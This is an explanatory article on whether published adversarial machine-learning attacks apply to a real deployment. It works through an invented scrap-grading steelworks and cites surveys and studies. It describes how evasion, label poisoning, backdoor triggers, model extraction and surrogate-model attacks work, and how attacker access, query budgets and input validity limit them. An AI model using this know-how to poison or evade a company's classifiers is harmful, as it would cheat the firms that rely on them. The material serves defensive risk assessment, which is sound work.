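# Deciding whether a published attack on machine learning applies to a particular industrial deployment

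## What it means for a published attack to apply to a deployment

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. An attacker can tamper with those examples, or prepare an input that the model gets wrong but a person would get right. Researchers mostly study such attacks on public datasets and standalone models. Companies run their own models on their own data, inside larger systems of software, equipment and staff, so it is often unclear what a laboratory result means for them.

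Suppose a research group publishes a method that makes an image classifier fail on 95% of the pictures in a public collection of animals and household objects. A steelworks that grades scrap metal by camera cannot tell from that figure whether it should worry, because the figure was measured on one model and one set of pictures, with an attacker who could alter any pixel. The people with a reason to cheat the steelworks are scrap suppliers, who can rearrange a load of metal but cannot alter the image file.

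The paper and the steelworks are invented, as are all the figures about them. At the steelworks, a camera photographs each truckload of scrap, and a model assigns the load a grade, which sets the price. A better grade is worth 1,000 euros a load to the supplier. One supplier brings three loads a week and sees the grade on the invoice. Inspectors check 5% of loads. The engineers took a network that others had trained on public images and fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on 8,000 labelled loads of their own. They retrain it every quarter and include the loads whose grade a supplier disputed. The supplier sees about 39 grades between retrainings (three a week for 13 weeks), and a better grade on every load would bring in an extra 156,000 euros a year.

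### Applying, transferability and transfer learning

Asking whether the attack "transfers" to the steelworks is ambiguous, because machine-learning researchers already use that word for other things. Mixing up the meanings causes a good deal of confusion.

A published attack applies to a deployment if it would succeed against that deployment as it runs, using resources an attacker would be willing to commit. The deployment is the trained model together with its data, surrounding software, equipment and people in one use case. At the steelworks, it includes the camera, the invoice and the inspectors as well as the model.

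The condition about cost comes from ordinary computer security, where defenders rarely hope to make an attack impossible. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), which draws on experience with industrial systems, recommends designs in which a small effort by the defender forces the attacker to make a disproportionately large one. If a supplier had to spend 5,000 euros preparing each load to gain 1,000, the attack would not apply to the invented steelworks, even if it reliably fooled the model.

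Transferability is the tendency of inputs crafted against one model to fool another. For example, a supplier might train a scrap-grading model at home, find an arrangement of metal that it overrates, and discover that the steelworks' model overrates it too. Transferability matters a great deal to an outsider who cannot access the real model. But it is a relation between two models, so it does not establish whether an attack applies to the whole deployment. An attack that transfers well can still fail to apply because an inspector catches the load. A supplier could also learn from invoices alone which arrangements earn too high a grade, in which case the attack applies even though no second model was used.

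Transfer learning is the reuse of a model or data from one task or setting to learn or estimate something in another. The steelworks engineers used it when they started from a public image network, which suppliers can therefore access too. A tester who has few photographs of manipulated loads may also use it to draw on evidence from a setting with plentiful data.

### The attacks, and what a success rate counts

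Training data are the examples from which a model learns. At the steelworks, these are the 8,000 labelled loads and those added each quarter. Inference data are the inputs the model receives in use, such as a photograph of a truck at the gate. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) describes a model as a function f with parameters ω, the numbers that training adjusts. Training chooses ω so that f(X, ω) reproduces the labels Y of the training inputs X. The aim is for f(Xₜ, ω) to also come close to the correct labels Yₜ of new inputs Xₜ. An attacker who changes Xₜ can cause an error on that input without changing the model. Changing X or Y before training produces a different ω, and the damage lasts until someone retrains the model on clean data.

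Most published attacks fall into five types, some of which have several names. For instance, Grosse and colleagues call model extraction "model stealing".

| Attack | What the attacker does | Example at the invented steelworks |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Changes an input at inference time so that the model gives a wrong output | A supplier arranges the pieces so that the model takes a poor load for a good one |
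| Poisoning | Changes training data so that the trained model misbehaves | A supplier disputes correct low grades until wrong labels enter the quarterly retraining |
| Backdoor | Poisons the data, or tampers with a supplied model, so that a chosen input pattern triggers a chosen output | A supplier puts a blue drum on every load it disputes, and the retrained model comes to give any load with a blue drum the top grade |
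| Model extraction | Copies a model's behaviour by querying it | A competitor collects photographs and invoice grades and trains its own grader on them |
| Membership inference | Finds out whether a given record was in the training data | A dealer works out whether a rival's loads were among the 8,000 |

Attacks of each type differ in how much the attacker must know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, as an engineer with a copy of the model file would. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows nothing about the model's internals and has to work from its outputs, as the supplier does with the invoice.

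The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. It depends on which attempts are counted and where in the system success is measured. Suppose the invented paper started with 1,000 pictures, of which the model already got 100 wrong. The researchers attacked the other 900 and succeeded on 855. The success rate could fairly be reported as 95% of the pictures they attacked or 85.5% of the whole set. Suppose also that the supplier prepares 40 loads and the model overrates 20 of them. The success rate is 50% at the model's output. If the inspectors pick loads at random and always correct a wrong grade, they will on average catch one of the 20. The rate at the invoice, the only one the supplier cares about, is then 19 in 40, or 47.5%.

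### Evidence of a gap between studies and industry

The steelworks would have trouble finding a study that answered its question directly. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Industry* (Jedrzejewski, Thode and colleagues, 2024), a systematic review in *Computers & Security*, scored each study of adversarial machine learning in an industrial context for academic rigour and practical relevance. All the studies scored high on rigour and low on relevance. The reviewers conclude that researchers design and document this work thoroughly but give practitioners little that they can relate to their own situation. Papers that never mention an industrial setting are unlikely to be more relevant.

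*A method for evaluating rigor and industrial relevance of technology evaluations* (2011), a software engineering paper, describes validation in steps, the last of which is a trial in a real setting with real users and applications. By that standard, an attack that researchers have tried only on a public dataset is at an early stage, and the evidence for it has low industrial relevance, whatever its success rate. A factory's operators cannot tell from such evidence whether the attack would work in their plant, so it is too early for them to be either alarmed or reassured.

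The number of published attacks to consider also depends on the kind of data a deployment uses. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning via a Systematic Literature Review*, found extensive reviews of attacks on image and language models but only scattered research on tabular data, the rows and columns of a spreadsheet. *The Forgotten Domain*, a post about that review, adds that the models companies deploy most often, such as decision trees, use tabular data. A bank that scores loan applications from a table therefore has fewer published attacks to consider than the steelworks, which uses images, and will more often have to judge an attack developed for another kind of data.

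Practitioners already consider their own setting when they judge an attack. When the 139 respondents to the survey by Grosse and colleagues called an attack irrelevant, it was often because their application or the way they had deployed the model made it infeasible. They were judging whether the attack applied, though only while filling in a questionnaire. Attacks on machine learning still can't be dismissed, because the survey also found real cases of evasion and poisoning, although conventional security problems such as access control seemed the larger concern.

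A company also cannot safely rely on another company's judgement of which attacks matter most. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed 28 organisations and asked each which attack would hurt it most. Ten named poisoning, two named adversarial examples (the usual term for the inputs that an evasion attack produces), and none named adversarial examples made from physical objects. The interviewers suggest that the organisations had no physical products, such as cars or drones, to worry about. In the invented steelworks, a camera views objects that suppliers have arranged, so physical adversarial examples may well be the attack that would hurt it most.

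How concerned people are about these attacks may depend on their background. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals and tested for this link with Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. The test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing an association at least as strong as the observed one if none existed. The p-values were 0.017 for security education and 0.035 for security work experience. For machine-learning education and work experience they were 0.101 and 0.056, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Kakkad and colleagues conclude that concern is associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning. With only 12 respondents the evidence is weak, since one changed answer could move a p-value across the threshold. The result agrees with the larger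 survey by Grosse and colleagues, in which people who reported more prior knowledge, particularly of adversarial machine learning, also reported more concern about individual attacks.

On the academic side, Kakkad and colleagues gave 15 students two capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which a player manipulates a system until it reveals a hidden token. In the harder one, the student poisons the training data of a bakery's chatbot so that it misclassifies a popular cookie and customers cannot order it. Afterwards, more of the students saw a connection between machine learning and security. The exercise seems to work as teaching, but it casts the player as an insider who built the whole pipeline and holds the training dataset. A supplier who sees three grades a week has much less access, so a student who applied the lesson directly to the steelworks would overestimate what that supplier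 could do.

If people's concern about an attack depends on their professional training, a company's security engineer and data scientist may give different answers about the same model, and the difference will reflect their backgrounds more than the model. The company does better to start from facts about the deployment.

### The order of the checks

An assessor can take those facts in the following order.

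1. The attacker's access. Does anyone with a motive know what the attacker in the study knew, and can that person change what the study's attacker changed?
2. The possible inputs. Can the manipulated input occur at all, given the physics of the process or the logic of the records?
3. The system around the model. Does the wrong output get past other software, equipment and staff and bring the attacker the intended gain?
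4. The dependence on data. Did the attack succeed because of something in the study's training or inference data that the deployment's data lack?
5. Tests on substitute models. Does the attack work on a model that resembles the deployed one?
6. Tests on the use case's own data. How often does it work on data from the deployment itself, or from the process that the deployment serves?
7. Transfer learning. Where such data are scarce, what can the assessor borrow from related tasks, and how far can anyone trust the resulting estimate?

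The access check comes first because it requires a threat model, which *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* treats as the first step in securing any system. A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can change. The check is also quick. Someone who knows the steelworks can say in an afternoon who handles the model file, while photographing several hundred manipulated loads takes far longer. That person's answer can be compared with practitioners' answers about access in *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023).

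Failing an early check can settle the matter, while passing one cannot. The reason is that the attack has to get through every stage. Written as probabilities for the first three checks,

P(success) = P(access) × P(possible input, given access) × P(gain, given both).

No factor can exceed 1, so the product cannot exceed the smallest factor. If the supplier has a 1% chance of obtaining the model file, a white-box attack that needs the file has at most a 1% chance of success, even if it never fails in the laboratory. If the supplier certainly has the file, the first factor is 1, but the product can still be anywhere from 0 to 1. Tests on models and data estimate what the early checks do not settle, so an assessor who has already found a factor close to zero can usually skip them.

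A negative answer of this kind covers only the attack as published. A supplier without the model file might train a substitute model on 39 invoices a quarter and use it to craft the manipulation. That is a different attack, so the assessor has to start again by working out what access it requires. The answer also holds only while the fact behind it remains true. If the steelworks gave its suppliers an app that previewed the grade of any photograph, they would no longer have to wait for an invoice to learn the grade the model gives a load.

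## Comparing the attacker in the study with the attacker the deployment faces

The access check compares the attacker in the study with the one who has a reason to attack the deployment. Papers usually describe their attacker as white-box or black-box, but these labels are too coarse for the comparison. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) cites two studies that both assume a black-box attacker. In one, the attacker knows all the model's features (the numbers it receives as input), but in the other, the attacker has only the raw data from which the system computes those numbers.

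Many real attackers fit neither label. The vendor of a malware detector may use a well-known type of model but train it on private data. Outsiders may know some of the detector's features, such as the system calls a program makes, but not others, such as a secret reputation score.

### The four dimensions of the FAIL model

Suciu and colleagues describe an attacker along four dimensions, whose initials spell FAIL: features, algorithm, instances and leverage. Feature knowledge is the set of input features that the attacker can read, and leverage is the set that the attacker can change. Algorithm knowledge is the learning algorithm that the attacker uses to craft the attack, which may differ from the victim's. Instance knowledge is the set of labelled training examples that the attacker has. An assessor can fill in each dimension twice, once for the study and once for the deployment.

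| Dimension | Questions |
|---|---|
| Features | Which features could the owner keep secret? Can the attacker obtain their exact values? |
| Algorithm | Does the attacker know what class of algorithm the model uses? Are the training algorithm and the parameters secret? |
| Instances | Does the attacker know all of the training set, or part of it? Are the attacker's own examples enough to train a good classifier? |
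| Leverage | Which features can the attacker modify? What side effects do the modifications have? |

An attacker's leverage over the features is easy to overestimate. One of the systems that Suciu and colleagues studied predicts which software vulnerabilities criminals will exploit, using 72 features from Twitter and public vulnerability databases. An attacker can post tweets and buy accounts but cannot edit the databases, and the features that stay fixed may cancel out the effect of those the attacker changes. Posting tweets to make a word more common also has the side effect of raising the number of tweets, which is another feature. Keeping features secret gives less protection than it seems to, because an attacker can sometimes change a secret feature indirectly.

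The FAIL model treats the number of queries (inputs the attacker submits to see the output) as a budget constraint rather than a fifth dimension. Many black-box attacks depend on making enough queries, so the worksheet also needs a row for them.

### Finding what a study leaves unstated

A paper may leave out one of the dimensions. To find such gaps, Suciu and colleagues check whether the threat model specifies the attacker's limits on each dimension, and record "yes", "omitted" or "irrelevant". They also check whether the experiments evaluate the attack along each dimension.

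One example is an evasion attack by Carlini and colleagues. The attacker must have complete knowledge of the model and its parameters, so knowledge of the algorithm is marked "yes". The attack does not use the victim's training set, so knowledge of instances is marked "irrelevant". Carlini and colleagues do not discuss feature knowledge, so it is marked "omitted", and the study rests on an implicit assumption about it. An assessor can usually recover such an assumption from the experiment. If the researchers' program reads and changes every pixel, their attacker had full feature knowledge and full leverage.

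When the deployment's attacker is weaker than the study's, it matters whether the experiments also tested a weaker attacker. Carlini and colleagues also tried their attack without the target's parameters, which gives an assessor some evidence about an attacker who lacks the model file. Without such a test, the published success rate applies only to the stronger attacker and can be a poor guide to the weaker one. For example, Suciu and colleagues found that a different evasion attack rarely worked once the attacker lacked some of the features.

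The people who run the deployment should provide the answers for it, preferably in writing. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) proposes a security section for model cards, the documents that describe a model to its users. The section would record how many people can access the model, at what level, and how many queries the owner allows in a given period. *FRAME* (2025), a risk-assessment framework, contains similar questions, such as how easily an attacker could collect data resembling the training set.

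### How much access practitioners report

*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, a second survey by Grosse and co-workers, measured how often real projects give outsiders the access that studies assume. They recruited 271 practitioners between April and July 2023 through personal contacts, social media and online communities. In an anonymous questionnaire, they asked whether a third party could access the project's training data, submit inputs, see outputs or obtain the model itself.

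The largest group of respondents, 32.8%, let third parties submit queries and see the outputs but gave them no other access. Another 25.1% gave third parties no access at all, and 7.4% accepted inputs without showing the outputs. A further 25.1% left at least one of the four questions unanswered. Among the 203 who answered all four, about 44% allowed only queries with visible outputs and about 33% allowed no access.

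Only 4.1% of respondents reported the access that a white-box evasion attack needs, which is access to both the model and its inputs. For evasion attacks that don't need the model, the share was 34.6%. Few of these projects therefore face the attacker assumed in white-box results, at least among outsiders using channels that the respondents know about.

The survey also compared the number of queries that projects allow with the number that published attacks need. It took the published figures from existing reviews of 11 black-box evasion attacks and 40 papers on model extraction.

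| Number of queries | Evasion attacks needing this many | Extraction papers needing this many | Respondents allowing this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 36.5% |
| Under 100 | 2 | 5 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 9 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 16 | 7.4% |
| Over 100,000 | 0 | 10 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | – | – | 15.6% |

The remaining 19.1% gave no answer. Most of the evasion attacks need between 100 and 1,000 queries. Hardly any respondents reported a limit in that range, but counting only their projects would understate the research's relevance, because projects that allow more queries are also exposed. An attack needing 1,000 queries fits within the limits of every project in the last three rows, about 24% of the sample. Access tends to be all or nothing, so an average across projects is a poor estimate for any one of them.

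Published query counts may also be too low for a real service. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* cites recent studies that report success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. When the researchers attacked commercial cloud services directly, the attacks were less effective than those studies had suggested. They attribute the difference to common mistakes in the earlier evaluations.

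For poisoning, the survey drew on a review of 16 papers. The attacker altered 10–30% of the training data in 13 of them and more than 30% in the other three. The survey did not directly measure how much data an attacker could alter in practice, so it used the share that came from public sources as a proxy. Of the respondents, 30.3% used no public data and 20.4% took less than 10% of their data from public sources. The researchers estimate that at most 10.7% took 10–30% of their data from public sources and at most 30.3% took more.

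Whether data is public is an imperfect measure of how much of it an attacker can alter. It overstates the danger where an attacker controls only a few of the public sources, or where the company checks what it downloads. It can also understate the danger, as at the invented steelworks, which uses no public scrap photographs but whose training loads all came from suppliers with an interest in the grade. Still, if one supplier disputed all 39 loads in a quarter and every false label entered the 8,000 training examples, those labels would make up only about 0.5% of the set. That supplier could not carry out a poisoning attack that needs 10%, though the survey also mentions attacks that alter less than 3%.

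The survey's reported margin of error, around 6%, assumes something close to a random sample, but its respondents came through contacts and online groups. Over three quarters worked for companies headquartered in North America or Europe. The survey also counted clients as insiders, so its third-party figures may not include the access of a business partner such as a scrap supplier.

The answers are now more than three years old, and the recruiters turned away people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so the survey provides little evidence about the applications that companies have since built on language models. Newer surveys did not measure access or query limits. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) asked 62 people how safe they felt loading shared models, and Kakkad and colleagues asked about experience and opinions. The 2023 percentages can therefore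 indicate what is common, but they cannot replace the facts about a particular deployment.

### Why attackers may choose cheaper means

An attacker who has the necessary access may still prefer another method. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that economics drives both attackers and defenders, and that real attackers mostly succeed with simple tactics and guesswork. A gradient measures how a small change to each input number would alter the model's output. Many published attacks use it to find the most effective change, but computing it directly requires the model's parameters.

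Apruzzese and colleagues drew part of their evidence from a security company's detector of phishing pages, websites that imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages, so experts had to examine them by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. Apruzzese and colleagues looked closely at a small number of the others and found tricks that attackers have used for decades. They also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples.

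The experts saw only pages about which the detector was uncertain, so this evidence would miss very successful adversarial pages, which would make the detector confidently wrong. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge in their conference slides that they cannot yet prove their claim.

An attack that uses fewer queries is not always quicker to develop. In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. However, the third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave a cost in money and none counted human effort, so an assessor has to estimate the labour separately.

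*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about systems that detect network intrusions. Outsiders have no access to such a system's gradients, and its owners do not intend outsiders to query it. According to the paper, the most practical attacks are blind changes, which need neither knowledge of the model nor queries.

An attacker who cannot compute gradients may still be able to exploit a weakness found by a published attack that uses them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could make random changes and keep the best one. Finding the weakness this way takes many evaluations, either on the real model or on a surrogate.

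The assessor should write down the cheapest known way to reach the same goal as the published attack. In the steelworks example, a supplier could hide poor scrap under a layer of good metal without knowing anything about machine learning. While that trick works, few suppliers would pay for anything more elaborate. If the steelworks starts tipping out every load before photographing it, the trick stops working and the published attack becomes more attractive.

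### When ordinary controls are enough

A company may not need a robust model, one that an attacker cannot reliably force into a chosen behaviour, if most attackers lack the access an attack requires or use cheaper methods. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) make this case with a simple cost model in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. Robust models are usually less accurate on ordinary inputs.

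Let A be the accuracy of the normal model, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs cₙ and an error caused by an attack costs cₐ. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the normal model succeeds, while the robust model errs on attacked inputs only as often as on any others. Leaving training costs aside, the two models are equally expensive when

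cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp = cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z).

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this reduces to z = pA. If the normal model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using. Training it can also take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation. For these reasons, Raff and colleagues advise most companies against building one.

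The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption of equal costs. Solving the same equation for z without that assumption gives

z = cₐpA / (cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp).

If an error caused by an attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the robust model is worth using even at 86.3% accuracy, not counting the cost of training. Raff and colleagues accept that the two costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for instance when a fraudulent borrower moves the money abroad. At the invented steelworks, honest grading errors favour sometimes the buyer and sometimes the supplier, so they partly cancel out, while manipulated loads always cost the steelworks money. An assessor should estimate the two costs separately before relying on the general advice.

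Raff and colleagues also judge which attacks are realistic. They call white-box attacks impractical because anyone with that much access usually has an easier way to do harm. For example, someone who could secretly alter a hospital's scans could more easily alter the patient's record. They consider black-box evasion realistic, as well as grey-box evasion, in which the attacker knows some of the details. They think companies can deal with model extraction and leaks of training data by other means, and they call poisoning unrealistic. These ratings rest on their own judgement, and the one for poisoning doesn't fit the steelworks, where a supplier can introduce false labels just by disputing grades.

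The recommended controls are mostly ordinary. A company can require users to register before they receive predictions, add handwritten rules, and retrain the model so that an attack stops working. It can also cryptographically sign each training example and its label so that any later change can be detected. A signature would not stop the scrap supplier, though, because the label would already be false when the steelworks signed the record. A person would have to check disputed loads before their records entered the training set.

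Random audits help to estimate p. Suppose inspectors at the invented steelworks examine 300 randomly chosen loads and find no manipulation. If they would have recognised any manipulation, the steelworks can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of loads are manipulated. At a rate of 1%, inspectors would find no manipulation in 300 loads only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

Schneier (2023), in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, also argues that machine-learning security depends largely on conventional computer security. Both he and Raff and colleagues accept that adversarial attacks are real. In the version of their paper published in 2025, Raff and colleagues limit their claim to a majority of applications and to immediate needs. They recommend robust models for governments, high-value targets such as banks, and companies whose models become part of other companies' products.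 They also expect adversarial attacks to eventually become the easiest option if a company improves only its conventional security.

### How the attacker's access can change

The main objection to relying on an attacker's limited access is that the attacker may later gain more. Raff and colleagues review a case in which a misconfigured web service let anyone obtain the training data and code of a facial recognition service. In another, researchers took apart the detector that the antivirus company Cylance distributed to customers, found strings of text that made a file look harmless, and added them to malicious files.

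Attackers can also have more access than the owner realises. A Proofpoint spam filter put information about its decisions in the headers of each email. Attackers could collect this information, train a copy of the filter and use the copy to craft messages. If asked whether outsiders could see the filter's outputs, the owner might have sincerely answered "no", which is one reason to inspect the invoices, logs and headers sent outside the company instead of relying on a questionnaire.

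Insiders have access that outsiders lack, and a supplier who hopes to gain 156,000 euros a year from the invented steelworks could afford to pay one a large bribe for a copy of the model file. Raff and colleagues would reply that a bribed engineer could change the grades in the database instead, and for a single load that is probably easier. But the engineer would have to help again with each new change, and each may leave a trace, while a stolen model file stays useful until the model is next retrained. Which route suits the supplier better depends largely on how well the company logs changes to its records.

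An attacker can gain partial access to a model without stealing anything if the model was built on a public one. In the 2023 survey, 48.1% of respondents fine-tuned models made by third parties. Suppliers can't get the steelworks' fine-tuned parameters from the public network behind its model, but they can infer the probable architecture and use the network as a good starting point for a surrogate model. An attacker's access can also change, so each answer on the worksheet should include a date and a note of what would alter it, such as a data breach, a dishonest employee or a new product feature.

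### The worksheet for the steelworks

Suppose the attacker in the invented paper doesn't have the model file but can submit 1,000 queries to find an alteration that works. The completed worksheet, with all entries invented, might look like this.

| | Attacker in the paper | Supplier at the steelworks |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Knows every pixel value | Knows the load but never sees the camera's photograph |
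| Algorithm | Does not need to know it | Could guess the base network but lacks the fine-tuned parameters |
| Instances | Needs none | Has the grades of its own past loads |
| Leverage | Can change any pixel | Can choose and arrange the metal in its own loads |
| Queries | 1,000, with an immediate answer | Three a week, with the answer on an invoice |

At 156 loads a year, 1,000 queries would take the supplier about 6.4 years. During that time the steelworks would retrain its model about 25 times, and what the supplier learned from an early version might not hold for a later one. Some of the answers would also be misleading, because about eight invoices a year may show an inspector's grade instead of the model's.

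Time is a bigger obstacle than money. If each trial load required 50 euros of extra labour, 1,000 trials would cost 50,000 euros, less than a third of what the supplier could gain in a year. Suppliers could save time by pooling their invoices, but it would take 26 suppliers of the same size to collect 1,000 grades between two retrainings. The 1,000-query attack does not apply to the steelworks unless suppliers cooperate on that scale or find a faster way to see grades.

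The same calculation does not rule out attacks that need fewer queries. An attack needing 30 queries would take ten weeks and leave the supplier nine loads, worth up to 9,000 euros, before the next retraining. An attack needing none, such as a fixed pattern already known to mislead image models, could start with the next truck. The supplier's only remaining disadvantage is having less control over the image, because the published pattern is made of pixels and the supplier has to reproduce it in scrap metal.

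## Checking that the manipulated input can occur in the deployment

Reproducing a published pixel pattern in scrap metal may be impossible. Most attacks in the literature change the numbers that the model receives (the feature space), while the supplier works with the real objects from which the system computes those numbers (the problem space). Most sets of pixel values don't correspond to any load that could be on a truck, so an attack that fools a model every time in the laboratory may never occur at the gate.

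### How changing an object differs from changing its features

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, write φ for the function that converts an object z, such as a program, into a feature vector x = φ(z). A feature-space attack looks for a change δ that makes the model assign x + δ to the class the attacker wants. The attacker then needs a real object whose features are x + δ. Often no such object exists, or nobody knows how to construct it, because φ has no inverse.

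An attacker who works on real objects instead applies a sequence of changes, T, to the object z. Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints on T.

- Available transformations: the attacker can make only certain changes, for instance adding code to an app but not removing any.
- Preserved semantics: the object must still serve the attacker's purpose. Malware that gets past a detector is useless if it no longer runs.
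- Plausibility: a person who examines the object must find it believable.
- Robustness to preprocessing: the effect must survive any steps before the model, such as image compression or the removal of unused code.

Meeting these constraints usually alters features that the attacker had no wish to change. Someone who adds a function call to an app must also add valid parameters and whatever other code the call depends on. Pierazzi and colleagues write these side effects as η, so the features of the finished object are

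φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η.

The side effects can help or hinder the attacker, and the same addition can have different side effects in different programs. Because x + δ leaves out these side effects, a success rate measured on it is for a different input from the one the deployment would receive.

Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that a real attack can exist only if there is a feature-space attack that respects the constraints on the features. If there is one, and the attacker also knows ways to set the features to any permitted values, a real attack must exist. Someone who can edit an image file can set the features this way, but a scrap supplier cannot. For the steelworks, a successful pixel attack therefore doesn't settle whether the supplier could carry out a real one, but a thorough search that finds no pixel attack is some evidence that the supplier would fail too.

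### Why limits on the size of a change do not carry over

Researchers usually limit how much an attack can change an image, and they measure the change with a norm. L₀ counts the changed features, L₂ is the straight-line distance between the original and altered vectors, and L∞ is the largest change to any one feature. Such limits make sense for images because all pixels share one scale and people overlook small changes.

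Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024) point out in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* that L₂ and L∞ are meaningful for tabular data only when every feature is a number on a common scale. If each field of a loan application could change by at most 5, an applicant could go from one child to six but could not add 6 euros to a declared income. L₀, which counts the altered fields, is more useful because each alteration may take the attacker money or effort, but it does not measure whether the new values are consistent with each other.

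Network traffic and sensor readings raise similar problems. A sender can pad a message with a lot of harmless data, but a tiny formatting error may get a packet rejected. A temperature reading can drift far over an hour but cannot plausibly change that much in a second.

A pixel limit doesn't suit the steelworks either, even though its model uses images. The limit allows faint patterns that no arrangement of metal could produce. It also rules out moving a girder, which any supplier can do, because that changes thousands of pixels.

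### Records whose fields must agree

Itzhakev and colleagues give body-mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, as an example of a field that depends on others. Suppose an applicant for health insurance is 1.75 m tall and weighs 90 kg, which gives a BMI of 29.4. An attacker gets a lower rate from the model by changing only the BMI, to 24. The record is now invalid, because a person of that height with a BMI of 24 weighs 73.5 kg. A valid attack has to change the weight as well, and the effect of the new weight on the model's output may cancel the benefit.

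Whether the invalid record can occur depends on the insurer's software. If the software calculates BMI itself, the record cannot occur. If applicants type height, weight and BMI into a form and nothing checks that they agree, the record will reach the model and the attack may apply. An assessor needs to find out where each dependent field comes from before ruling out the attack.

Most dependencies between fields are less exact, so Itzhakev and colleagues train regression models to predict dependent fields from the others and update those fields after each change. They then check the samples with anomaly detection, which flags records unlike the genuine ones. They compare each sample only with genuine records of the class that the attacked model assigned to it, so a manipulated loan application that the model approves has to resemble genuine approved applications. They also check which features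 drove the decision, because a sample with ordinary values may still be classified for unusual reasons.

Silva (2025), in *Robust Machine Learning Against Adversarial Attacks*, measured how much validity can matter. Silva built a testing tool called AURORA and tried it on 100 network flows, each a table row summarising a connection between computers. The flows were split equally between normal traffic and three kinds of attack, and both models had classified all of them correctly beforehand.

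Many of the altered flows were impossible because of how tabular data stores categories. The protocol, for example, might be recorded in several columns, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the rest. Attacks developed for images treat these columns as ordinary numbers, so they may write −1 in one or mark two protocols at once. Silva repaired such categories after the attack and, for the decision-tree model, also rounded fields that must hold whole numbers. The table gives the share of the 100 flows for which the attack changed the model's output class.

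| Attack | Decision trees, unrepaired | Decision trees, valid | Neural network, unrepaired | Neural network, valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 73% | 9% | 81% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump | 76% | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| Carlini and Wagner | – | – | 13% | 2% |
| A2PM, designed for valid tabular data | – | 1% | – | 11% |

The 100% would have badly misled an assessor, but the zeros are not reliable either. The image attacks searched for changes without checking whether they were valid, and the repair then reversed many of those changes. A2PM looked for valid changes from the start and succeeded on 11 flows against the same neural network. The repair also did not check whether related fields agreed, such as a flow's total bytes and the bytes sent by its source, so some of the surviving samples may still be impossible.

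Silva's results also show that distance is a poor substitute for validity. AURORA can discount a success rate when the altered samples lie too far from the originals. For the unrepaired Boundary Attack, the distances were similar, at 474 for the decision trees and 459 for the neural network. The decision trees used raw data, in which one column had such large values that the permitted distance was 1,277,308, so their success rate stayed at 73%. The neural network used rescaled data with a permitted distance of about 12, and its success rate fell from 81% to 0.1%.

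### Network traffic

Altered traffic has to follow network protocols, or a firewall will reject it. It also has to remain harmful. *Functionality-Preserving Adversarial Machine Learning for Robust Classification in Cybersecurity and Intrusion Detection* (McCarthy, Ghadafi and colleagues, 2022) calls this second requirement functionality preservation.

Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Toward Realistic Adversarial Attacks in IDS*, reproduced an attack that follows rules of this kind. It changes a flow's duration, number of packets, and bytes received and sent, then recalculates the fields that depend on them. For example, if a flow of 6,000 bytes lasts 20 seconds instead of 10, its rate must fall from 600 to 300 bytes per second. The attack was tested on a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. Although the model's overall accuracy fell only from 0.99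 to 0.87, it no longer recognised any distributed denial-of-service traffic, in which many machines flood a target.

The rules keep the numbers consistent, but they do not test whether the flood still overwhelms its target. Slowing a flood down until it looks harmless may also make it too weak to do so. An assessor would have to generate the traffic and send it to a test server to find out.

Ennaji and colleagues also propose a Transferability Feasibility Score for attacks crafted on a surrogate model:

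TFS = α·f + β·A + γ·D.

Here f is the number of features common to both models divided by the number that either uses, A is the similarity of the models' settings, and D is the similarity of their training data. The weights α, β and γ come from a regression on observed success rates. A higher score means a less realistic attack, because the attack relied on a resemblance between the models that an outsider could rarely achieve. The reproduced attack scored 0.52, with f = 1.0, A = −0.61 and D = 0.61.

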